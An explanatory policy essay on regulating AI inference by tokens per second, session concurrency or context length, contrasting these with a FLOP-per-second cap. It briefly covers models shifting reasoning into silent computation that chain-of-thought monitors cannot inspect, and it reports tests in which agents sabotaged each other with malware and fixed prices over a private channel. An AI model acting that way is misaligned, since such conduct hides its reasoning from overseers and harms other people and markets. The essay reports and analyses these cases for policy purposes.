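# Regulating tokens per second, concurrency or context length instead of FLOP per second

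## What does a limit on FLOP per second restrict, and what does it leave free?

A compute-rate cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations an AI system may perform each second while it runs. These are floating-point operations (FLOP), mostly additions and multiplications, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The cap would apply to inference, which is running a trained model to produce output. Most of the law on AI computation concerns training, the long computation that produces the model.

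People who want a cap on FLOP per second worry about AI systems that work much faster than humans, or in far greater numbers. Limiting computation looks like a way to control both, because computation requires specialised, expensive chips that few companies make. But the cap leaves the operator, meaning the company or body that runs the model, free to use the same allowance for a few fast conversations or many slow ones, and for a big model or a small one. A regulator could instead limit one of the following: the text a system produces per second, the conversations it holds at once, the text it can take into account, or the computation it uses on a single task. Whether any of these limits would work better depends on what a cap on FLOP per second already restricts.

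### Where the operations go

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A session is one running sequence of input and output, and it is processed in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the input, and the chips can handle many tokens in parallel because all of that text is already available. In decode, the model generates its answer step by step because each token depends on the ones before it.

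Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The serving software stores intermediate values for each token in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values") so that it doesn't have to recompute the earlier text at every step. In standard transformers, the design behind most language models, this cache grows in proportion to the context, and every session needs its own.

All sessions share the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each decode step the chips have to fetch the weights from memory, which takes a long time compared with the arithmetic that follows. Operators therefore batch sessions, running many together so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters, the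 weights used to compute that token. These can be a small part of the total.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, splits the arithmetic cost of a token into two parts. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so N active parameters cost 2N FLOP. Attention, the step that relates the new token to the earlier ones, adds 4 × layers × heads × head dimension FLOP for every token of context. (Layers are the successive stages of the network, heads are the parallel comparisons within a stage, and the head dimension is the length of the vectors they compare.) Call that product a and the context length L. With n sessions that each put out r tokens per second, the total comes to roughly

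F = n × r × (2N + aL)

For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, a is about 2.6 million FLOP per context token, and attention takes as much compute as the weights once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens. Attention is therefore negligible in a short exchange but not in a program that keeps a large body of code in its context. The formula also leaves out prefill, where each input token takes roughly the same 2N FLOP, so it understates the load of a system that processes many input tokens and generates few.

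The value of a also depends on the design. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses a variant of attention that, by Erdil's account, quadruples this part of the arithmetic but makes the KV cache far smaller. Designers can therefore trade memory against operations, and a limit on FLOP/s restricts only the operations.

### Aguirre's cap

In March 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed a detailed version of the cap in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He wants governments to prevent AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and expects hard caps on computation to keep AI from "being too powerful and operating too quickly".

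The essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes that countries hosting AI systems cap the total computation behind any output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP and the rate of inference at 10^20 FLOP/s. They could adjust both caps. Reporting would begin at 10^25 FLOP of total computation or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s to very roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of the newer B200s. On the H100 estimate, the cap on the rate is equivalent to about 100,000 chips. An operator who stayed at least ten times below the caps could also claim protection from the strict liability that Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems.

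The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define the capped quantity, the Inference Compute Rate, as the computation that goes into the next output divided by the time between outputs. That computation includes every operation whose result could have changed the output. Training counts towards each output's total, but it drops out of the rate because it is the same from one output to the next. For a network that runs at a steady pace, Aguirre approximates the rate as the total speed of the cluster running it.

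The definition and the shortcut can give very different rates. Suppose ten million customers hold separate conversations with one model on one cluster. Nothing in one conversation can change an answer in another, so under the definition each has its own tiny rate, while under the shortcut the rates are added together. Elsewhere Aguirre describes the cap as applying to a system of connected neural networks and other software. This suggests an intermediate reading, in which sessions are added together only when they pass results to each other, as in a team of AI agents on one project. That reading fits the purpose best, but the regulator would have to know which sessions exchange information. The shortcut is much easier to apply, but it could put an ordinary chat service over the cap just because the service is large.

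Besides the cap, the same chapter lists other tools that chipmakers could build in. One is a meter that stops the hardware after a licensed amount of inference, which Aguirre would count in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. Another is a limit on how fast a model may run. The proposal thus already includes limits on something other than FLOP/s, though Aguirre gives no figures for them.

### What 10^20 FLOP/s allows

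Suppose the cap applies to the whole cluster, and the cluster runs a model with N = 10^11 active parameters. If we ignore attention, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the cap allows about 5 × 10^8 tokens per second. An operator can run 10 million sessions at 50 tokens per second each, or about 670,000 at 750, with the same F. Switching to a model with a tenth of the active parameters would allow ten times as many tokens per second at the same F.

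Neither of those speeds brings a single session near the cap. At 750 tokens per second, one session needs 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 15 percent of one H100's peak. To slow that session with a FLOP/s limit alone, a regulator would have to set the limit below the capacity of a single chip, which would rule out almost any commercial service. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits the total number of tokens per second that models of a given size can produce. If "operating too quickly" means one system reasoning faster than people can follow, the cap does almost nothing to prevent it. The cap is more useful if the worry is how much a very large collective of systems gets done in a day.

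A fixed limit on FLOP per second also restricts less over time, because better methods achieve more with the same number of operations. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year, and concedes that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved at that rate. Over five years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of nearly 100. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would then permit what takes about 10^22 FLOP/s today, unless regulators had lowered the cap, as the proposal allows.

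### Capacity and operations performed

"FLOP/s" can mean the number of operations per second a chip could perform or the number it actually performs, and the two differ widely in inference. Under ideal conditions, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Erdil assumes it sustains at most 70 percent of this in practice. Decode often achieves much less because of memory limits.

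*How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) sets out the roofline model, a standard engineering tool that relates the operations in a workload to the bytes the chip has to move for it. The break-even point is the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that ratio, memory limits the chip's speed to its bandwidth times the operations per byte. An H100 has a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second, so its break-even point is around 300 operations per byte. Decoding a single session with 16-bit weights takes two operations for every two bytes of weights, a ratio of one, so the chip runs at about a third of one percent of its peak. A batch of about 300 sessions would raise the ratio to the break-even point, at least in the simplest version of Erdil's model.

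Very fast serving also widens the gap between a cap on operations performed and a cap on peak capacity. Erdil calculates that H100s can run Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at 152 tokens per second at most, using 24 chips. Communication delays between chips are mostly what prevent higher speeds. If those 24 chips serve a single session, they perform about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, a thousandth of their combined peak. A cap of 10^20 operations per second would therefore allow 4.7 million such sessions if it applied to operations performed, but only about 4,200 if it applied to peak capacity. This comparison is extreme, since operators under a capacity cap would batch more sessions and recover much of the difference. Still, a capacity cap does constrain fast, wasteful serving, which a cap on operations performed hardly affects.

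Aguirre's definition counts operations performed, but the shortcut, cluster speed, could mean either the operations a cluster performs per second or the most it could perform. A statute would have to specify which, along with the precision of the numbers. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers at twice the rate of 16-bit ones, so an operator can double the chip's nominal FLOP/s by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit, without changing the hardware. Aguirre's estimate that 100 B200s equal 1,000 H100s probably compares the two chips at different precisions.

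President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 used a per-second figure for computing clusters. *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, an article in DatacenterDynamics, noted that the order left the numerical precision unclear.

### The law so far

That executive order is the closest the law has come to a compute-rate threshold. According to the text on GovInfo, companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". Aguirre's cap uses the same number, but the order was based on peak capacity, concerned training, and required only a report, whereas Aguirre wants a ceiling. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

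The remaining thresholds apply to the total computation that went into a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed three regimes in September 2026, none of which imposes a duty on inference: the EU AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training; the rescinded American order, which required reporting above 10^26; and an emerging, non-statutory British code.

California and New York also set their thresholds by total training computation. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an amendment that became law in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act into line with it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Both laws count computation used for fine-tuning and later modifications toward the total, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a wider comparison by the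 Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs through June 2026, finds American bills that set their scope by training computation, training cost or revenue. (It makes the common mistake of spelling out FLOPs as operations per second, but the thresholds are totals.) The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI also uses training FLOP, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe in *Beyond FLOPs*.

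According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the newest federal measure, Executive Order 14409 from June 2026, invites companies to voluntarily show the government certain models before release. The order selects those models by their abilities in cyber operations, not by computation.

The EU's count of training compute includes some inference. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must count the generation of synthetic training data. A model generates this data by running, and that inference counts because the data is used for training. The count excludes the reasoning a finished model does for a customer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thinks the Act's phrase about cumulative training computation would have to be stretched quite far to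 cover the gains from such reasoning.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that this omission undermines the thresholds, because a model often does better on a task if it spends more computation on it, for example by reasoning longer or trying many times. As a rule of thumb, he treats each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under every general threshold above, could perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) give similar estimates. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute,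 and that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

Ord's argument assumes only that inference can substitute for training. It doesn't depend on the reports from leading laboratories, current when Ord wrote, which suggested that pretraining had begun to disappoint. How far inference can substitute for training is less certain. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference brings no improvement, but points out that OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

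Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators count inference towards the existing thresholds. Ord sees a serious difficulty with this. A training threshold can separate models that could be dangerous from those that could not before anyone uses them. Once inference counts, which group a model falls into depends on what a particular user does with it on a particular day.

A compute-rate cap avoids that difficulty, since it applies to the running system regardless, but it doesn't close the loophole. With 10^11 active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Ten thousand times that is 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 at peak speed would perform in about half an hour. An operator could therefore raise a model's performance on one important problem while staying five orders of magnitude below 10^20 FLOP/s. The cap would restrict doing this for everyone, because it allows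 500,000 ordinary answers of that length per second but only 50 of the amplified ones. Ord makes the same point about the supply of chips. If a new model needs 100 times the inference, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the day of release, or run them all at a hundredth of the speed.

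## Would a limit on tokens per second slow an AI system down?

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s lets a single session run as fast as the hardware allows. A limit on tokens per second could slow that session directly, but "tokens per second" can mean two things. The stream rate, r in the formula for F, is the number of output tokens per second within one session. The aggregate token rate, n × r, is the total over all of an operator's sessions.

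The same machines can serve one user very quickly or produce far more text in total by serving many users more slowly. In *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides from Nvidia, Sankaralingam models a group of 128 chips running DeepSeek-V3. They could give a single user about 2,400 tokens per second, or give some 2,700 users 42 tokens per second each, for a total of 114,000. A stream limit of 100 tokens per second would forbid the first arrangement and permit the second, though the second produces almost 50 times as much text. An aggregate limit of 10,000 tokens per second would permit the first and forbid the second.

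A limit on tokens per second makes a particular conversation or agent slower only if it applies to each stream separately. An aggregate limit works much like a FLOP/s cap, except that a token from a large model counts the same as one from a small model. An operator who reaches the aggregate limit can turn customers away and keep the remaining sessions at full speed.

### What makes a session fast

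Erdil models the time a system needs for each token as

time per token = communication + the larger of (memory reading, arithmetic)

Chips can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Communication between chips adds to that time, because chips that share a model have to wait for each other's results.

Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. One H100 can't hold that much in memory, but if it could, reading all the weights at 3.3 terabytes per second would take 42 milliseconds for each token, which allows about 24 tokens per second. Splitting the weights across 26 chips cuts the reading time to 1.6 milliseconds. But the chips have to combine their partial results four times in each of the 80 layers, which adds 2.6 milliseconds in the simpler version of Erdil's model. The total of about 4.3 milliseconds gives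 234 tokens per second. The arithmetic for a single session would take around five microseconds, so chips with twice the FLOP/s would make almost no difference.

Adding more chips doesn't help either. With 52 chips, reading time falls to 0.8 milliseconds but communication time rises to 4 milliseconds, so the session slows to about 209 tokens per second.

When the context is short, faster memory speeds up a model only modestly. Erdil estimates that doubling the bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20 percent or less. Groq's chips had up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100, yet the fastest service on Nvidia hardware was only two to three times slower than Groq's. Bandwidth matters more when the context is long, because the chips have to read a session's KV cache again for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the cache for 100,000 tokens of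 context is 36 gigabytes per session. With eight such sessions in a batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than reading the 244 gigabytes of weights that the sessions share, and memory bandwidth becomes the main constraint.

All of this makes it hard for a regulator to infer the stream rate from an operator's chips. In November 2026, one session of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran at 848 tokens per second on an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The same rack had reached 596 about a month earlier, so a rule about hardware would not have covered the 42 percent increase.

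### How fast models run now

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could generate up to 750 output tokens per second for a small group of customers. That is up to 14 times the speed of the Standard service, which implies that Standard generates about 54 tokens per second. The faster version runs on processors from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras (2026) attributes the speed to memory right beside the processor's cores. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers, and only small intermediate results travel between wafers. The company also reports that the weights and their precision are the same as on the Standard service. If so, the computation per token hardly changed, and the gain came from moving less data.

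OpenAI has since sped up a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on more conventional chips. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) reports that Ultrafast mode runs at up to eight times the speed of Standard mode, but doesn't give either speed in tokens per second. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to model providers, records a median of 84 tokens per second for Astra's intermediate Fast mode. For a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI advertises Fast mode speeds of up to 2.5 times Standard in *Fast mode for API Customers*. If that ratio holds for Astra, Standard runs at about 34 tokens per second and Ultrafast at about 270. This is a rough guess, since both ratios are maximums.

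Independent measurements show that less capable models can be faster still. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Mercury 2, from Inception Labs, first at 939 tokens per second, ahead of the next model at 436. Sankaralingam thinks established technology can reach 5,000 tokens per second for one user, while 50,000 or more would need new algorithms and more flexible hardware. Both projections come from a performance model, and no service runs a frontier model at close to these speeds.

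A limit of 1,000 tokens per second on each stream would affect almost no current services. A limit of 100 would mostly affect the premium tiers, and a limit of 10 would slow down almost everything. Companies already measure and guarantee this rate. For example, OpenAI offers Fast mode customers a 99 percent guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Faster tokens and finished work

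An AI agent spends some of its time writing and some waiting for tools, such as for a test suite to run, a web page to load or a simulation to finish. Suppose a task takes 200,000 output tokens and one hour of waiting. At 750 tokens per second, the agent writes for four and a half minutes and finishes after 64 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, it writes for 67 minutes and finishes after 127. The task would take at least an hour at any speed, and a limit that made the model write 15 times more slowly would only about double the total time.

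Many tasks involve much less waiting. Cerebras tested the Standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample from GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal documents and financial models, and Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster. If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, generating them took up about 88 percent of the time on Standard. A limit at the Standard speed would seriously restrict this kind of work, making it take 5.6 times as long as on Ultrafast. However, Cerebras sells chips and ran the tests itself, and the true percentage depends on how close Ultrafast came to its maximum speed.

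Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. But these are different models running in different agent software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token speed.

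Operators could also respond to a limit by making models that need fewer tokens. They already have a reason to, because tokens cost money. In the coding tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used a third of the tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used at its maximum setting, and scored two points higher. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times as high, so the two models cost about the same per task.

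The table applies that improvement to the example. All times include the hour of waiting.

| Stream rate (tokens per second) | Minutes with 200,000 tokens | Minutes with a third as many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 727 | 282 |
| 50 | 127 | 82 |
| 100 | 93 | 71 |
| 750 | 64 | 61 |
| 5,000 | 61 | 60 |

At a fixed 50 tokens per second, the model that uses fewer tokens saves 45 minutes. That is more than two thirds of the time the operator would save by going from 50 to 750 tokens per second. A fixed limit on tokens per second therefore becomes less restrictive over time, just as a fixed limit on FLOP/s does.

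Regardless of the model's efficiency, a per-stream limit on tokens per second slows an agent's writing and reasoning between actions, but the actions themselves can be as fast and numerous as the software allows. For example, an agent can write a 500-token program that searches a million files or sends ten thousand messages. Even at five tokens per second, writing it takes less than two minutes, and the program then runs at the speed of an ordinary computer.

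If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, a limit on tokens per second in each stream would help somewhat. OpenAI describes researchers who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and who can now go through several rounds in a working day. A limit would undo some of that speedup. It would do little where the experiments themselves are slow, as large training runs are, because token speed isn't the bottleneck there.

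### A limit at human speed

A natural limit is the speed at which a person can read, so that someone could follow the model's reasoning as it appears. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a review of reading studies, estimates the average adult's silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, and reading aloud at 183. Using the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words, that is about 5.3 tokens per second for silent reading and 4 for reading aloud.

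GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard speed is about ten times reading speed, and Ultrafast is about 140 times. A limit at reading speed, 5.3 tokens per second, would outlaw today's ordinary services as well as the exceptionally fast ones. It would affect reasoning models most, since they often write a long passage of working before the answer. With 1,000 tokens of working, the customer would wait over three minutes for the reply to begin. The task in the example would take eleven and a half hours.

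Limiting each stream to reading speed would let one person read one session as it ran, if they did nothing else. But an operator with ten thousand sessions would need ten thousand readers, and the limit wouldn't require the operator to have any. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, the FLOP/s cap allows 5 × 10^8 tokens per second, enough to keep more than 90 million people reading without a break. Even someone reading along might not be able to step in, because a command that deletes a database may be ten tokens long, which at reading speed leaves two seconds to object. A mandatory pause before certain actions would more directly give a person time to stop an agent, and the model could run at any speed between pauses.

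The case for a higher limit, say 100 tokens per second, is more modest. Such a limit would keep AI from getting much faster than most people have already experienced, and most users would lose nothing. It would mainly hurt people who need speed for good reasons, such as the security teams Er mentions, which must respond to a cyberattack while it is happening. The limit would slow these teams down, while an attacker running an open-weight model on private hardware could ignore it. An exemption for emergencies would help, but fast hardware would then have to be kept ready, and the regulator would have to police what people use it for.

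### What counts as an output token?

For an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time, the count is obvious. Several techniques make it less so.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model then checks all of them in one pass. Each draft token is accepted with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned it. At the first rejection, the large model replaces the rejected token, the remaining drafts are discarded, and a new round starts. Erdil notes that the resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone. In realistic cases, the technique can halve the time per token.

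Should the rejected drafts count towards the limit? If the small model drafts five tokens per round and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, a round produces 3.4 tokens of output on average. A limit of 100 tokens per second that counted every draft would then let only about 67 through to the customer. Counting drafts seems wrong, because the discarded ones add nothing to what the system can think or say. The better rule is to count only the tokens that remain in the text. The speed-up from the technique then shows up in the stream rate, where the limit applies to it. (Under Aguirre's definition for FLOP/s, the rejected drafts would count, since they could have changed the output.)

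That rule needs an exception for discarded text that improves the output. For example, an operator could have a model write a hundred complete answers, pick the best and delete the others. A regulator could ask whether each possible output would have been equally likely without the discarded text. That is true of speculative decoding but not of picking the best of a hundred answers, so all hundred should count. If each answer runs in its own session, a stream limit wouldn't slow them, and only an aggregate limit would register the extra text.

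Multi-token prediction is easier to regulate. The model itself proposes several upcoming tokens in a single pass, instead of relying on a smaller model to propose them. This is a problem only if a statute counts passes through the network rather than tokens, because an operator who got three tokens from each pass could then generate text three times as fast within the same limit.

Diffusion language models are a harder case. They start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise the whole block in repeated passes until it is readable. Mercury 2 works this way, and its 939 tokens per second refers to finished text. If such a model revises a 256-token block 20 times, it delivers 256 tokens but makes 5,120 token-sized decisions. Unlike rejected drafts, the intermediate versions matter, because each pass builds on the previous one. A limit that counts only finished tokens would let the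 operator add passes to improve the answer without using more of the allowance, as long as the hardware is quick enough. Counting every revision would make the limit 20 times as strict for a diffusion model that writes no better than an ordinary one. Neither count is obviously right, and under either one a person would struggle to read along, because the text doesn't appear from left to right.

Even for ordinary models, a token is not a fixed amount of text. A model with a larger vocabulary can fit more characters into each token, and if it fits 25 percent more on average, it can write 25 percent more text under the same limit. A limit in characters or bytes would remove that advantage, but not the advantage of a model that has learned to convey the same information in fewer words.

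A model can also reason without producing tokens. An ordinary model ends each step by choosing a token, then continues from that token. Designers can instead feed the network's internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input. They can also run the data through the same layers several times before a token comes out. The model may work on a problem for many steps this way, and a meter on the output would read zero until it starts to answer.

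### The effect on readable reasoning

Probably the most serious objection to a stream limit is that it slows the reasoning a model writes out but leaves its unwritten reasoning as fast as before. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring software can inspect it for signs that a model misunderstands its task, cheats or plans something harmful. This text doesn't always match the model's actual reasoning, but it is one of the few ways to study that reasoning without analyzing the network's internals.

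A stricter limit gives developers a stronger incentive to replace written tokens with silent computation. Under a limit of r tokens per second, each token a model avoids writing saves 1/r seconds. If a developer moves half of the 200,000 tokens in the example into silent computation, this saves a little over two minutes at 750 tokens per second, 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second, and more than five hours at reading speed, minus the time the silent computation takes.

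Developers have this incentive even without a law, since written tokens take time and money. Outsiders can't easily tell how far developers have acted on it. Astra's two-thirds saving in tokens could come from more silent reasoning or only from less rambling and fewer false starts, and a token count wouldn't show which. But models are getting better at silent reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A stream limit would give developers more reason to use an ability they are already building.

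Defenders of the limit can reply that the law should count hidden computation as tokens. Whether this works depends on how the computation is hidden.

A limit on tokens per second works tolerably for a model that feeds its internal state back in. Each such step replaces one written token, so the regulator could count it as one. That removes the simplest way around the limit, but the internal state can carry far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while an internal state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits. A model may not use all of that capacity, but one such step could plausibly replace several written tokens.

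Extra passes through the same layers are harder to count because they don't come in token-sized units. The regulator could convert them, for example by dividing the additional FLOP by the 2N that an ordinary token takes. But the rule would then be a limit on FLOP/s for each session, set at a small fraction of one chip's capacity. Someone would have to work out how many of a chip's operations belonged to each of the hundreds of sessions in a batch. A token limit was appealing because it replaced this accounting with a number that companies already publish.

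The reply fails completely when better training enables a model to solve in a single ordinary pass a problem that used to take it a page of written working. Each token still takes 2N FLOP, but the model writes fewer of them. Because it performs no additional operations and has no hidden loop, no definition of a token will catch the change. The finding by Wang and colleagues suggests that more cases like this are likely, since it ties silent reasoning to pretraining and not to any special design.

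A legislator could instead exempt written reasoning from the limit, provided that the operator stores it and has it monitored. The limit would then apply only to final answers and instructions for tools. This would remove the incentive to keep reasoning unwritten, but it would no longer slow the model's thinking, which was the reason to prefer a stream limit over a cap on FLOP/s. The limit would still restrict how fast the system can answer and act, but a short command can set off a very large action.

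## Can a regulator limit how many AI sessions run at once?

A limit on the speed of each stream does not limit the number of streams. A regulator worried about the total amount of AI work would therefore want to limit concurrency, the number of sessions running at once (n in the formula for F). The regulator first has to decide what to count, because people use "copies", "instances" and "agents" to mean several different things.

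### Copies, sessions and agents

A copy of the weights is one complete set of a model's parameters, loaded into the memory of one or more chips. A server instance is the running program that holds a copy and answers requests with it. One server instance can handle many sessions at once by batching their requests.

An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the software then adds the result to the model's context. An agent usually occupies one session at a time, though it may use several in a row if the software starts a new one whenever the context fills up.

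A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of its task. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a description by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which sub-agents work in parallel "with their own context windows". Each is thus a further session, and an agent with five sub-agents at work takes up six. (Reid and colleagues call each running agent an "instance", which engineers also use for servers, so a statute should probably avoid the word.)

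An operator can sometimes run more sessions on the same chips by loading fewer copies of a model. Mistral Large 2, for example, has 244 gigabytes of weights and needs a 36-gigabyte KV cache for each session of 100,000 tokens. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. If the operator spreads one copy of the weights over all sixteen, the remaining memory holds 28 such sessions. If the operator loads four copies, one on every four chips, each copy leaves room for only two sessions, or eight in total. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, the single copy could serve nearly 290 sessions. An operator under a cap on copies would load fewer copies and put more sessions on each, so the rest of this section discusses caps on sessions.

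### Labour or coordination

A concurrency limit could serve two purposes. It could limit how much labour an operator can deploy, in which case every session counts toward the limit, including those that never affect each other. It could also limit the size of a group that can coordinate, because a large team might finish projects that no single session could or because nobody can follow what it does. In that case, only sessions that work together count.

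The choice matters because some work needs hardly any coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one version, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's flaws were in code that the independent agents weren't assigned to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. A limit on coordinating groups alone would let an attacker run this kind of search with any number of separate sessions.

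Coordination did help the group to specialise and build its own tools, and Anthropic expects it to beat uncoordinated search in future. A limit on group size might therefore restrict the gains from coordination in a way that a limit on total labour doesn't. It wouldn't prevent the failures that researchers have already observed in groups, because these occur with as few as three agents, and no plausible cap on concurrency is that low. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same piece of software, they sabotaged each other's work with increasingly aggressive malware. In a simulated market, between three and eight agents with a private channel began fixing prices almost immediately.

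### More work from the same number of sessions

Capping the number of sessions is a weak limit on labour because it doesn't account for how fast each session works. A thousand sessions produce 50,000 tokens per second if each runs at 50 tokens per second, and 750,000 if each runs at 750.

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives the effect on finished tasks. In any system where work arrives and leaves at a steady average rate,

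average concurrency = arrival rate × duration

By Little's law, if two customers enter a shop every minute and each stays for ten minutes, the shop contains 20 customers on average. The same law means that an operator running a fixed number of sessions finishes, per hour, that number of tasks divided by the hours each task takes. Halving the time per task doubles the output without changing the number of sessions.

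How much an operator gains from speed depends on whether a session counts while its agent waits for a tool. The earlier example had a task with 200,000 output tokens and an hour of waiting. Under a cap of 1,000 sessions, the operator could finish this many such tasks per hour:

| What counts towards the cap | At 50 tokens per second | At 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task, including waiting | 474 | 931 |
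| Only the time when the model is writing | 900 | 13,500 |

Counting a session for the whole task, including its pauses, makes the cap stricter. It would also count ordinary chats that sit idle most of the time, since a customer may leave a window open all day and type two questions. A regulator could exempt sessions that are waiting for a human and count those waiting for software, but operators would then have a reason to make an agent's pauses look like waits for a human.

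A cap on sessions would push operators towards fast, wasteful serving, which a stream limit is meant to prevent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), operators can already pay twice the price per token for an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster. An operator with 1,000 permitted sessions could use it to get the output of as many as 2,500. This is a poor deal for an operator who can open more sessions instead, but a good one under a legal cap. The price would rise steeply at higher speeds, because chips that serve one user very quickly produce far less text in total.

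### Merging, taking turns and splitting up

An operator can also do the same work with fewer sessions. One session can act as planner, programmer and reviewer in turn, instead of three sessions running side by side. This takes longer, but one session at 750 tokens per second generates as much text as fifteen sessions at 50.

Merging several agents into one may even improve the work. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. Only some of the facts were known to all four, and those facts pointed to the wrong answer. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of its settings,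 one agent serving everyone did better than a separate agent for each user.

These tests favour the single agent because everything it needs fits into one context, which won't be the case on a large project. Separate sessions can also check each other's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, an account of a mathematical project carried out by a team of agents, reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. A merged session can review its own work, but its earlier mistakes are still in its context when it does.

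Agents can take turns as well. Reid and colleagues consulted companies about the agents they use and found that some customer-facing systems pass a query from one agent to the next, often with only one active at any time. A hundred such specialised agents need only one session between them. Even agents that work in parallel can share sessions if the limit doesn't count agents that are waiting for a tool. In the example task, an agent at 750 tokens per second spends 7 percent of its time writing, so 1,000 permitted sessions could support about 14,500 agents. The software would store each agent's context while the agent waits and reload it when the tool has finished.

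An operator could also evade the limit by running several streams inside what it calls one session. For example, a customer can ask for a hundred answers to the same question in a single request, and the server can generate them in parallel from a shared KV cache. To prevent this, a statute would have to define a session as one running sequence of tokens, regardless of the account or request it belongs to.

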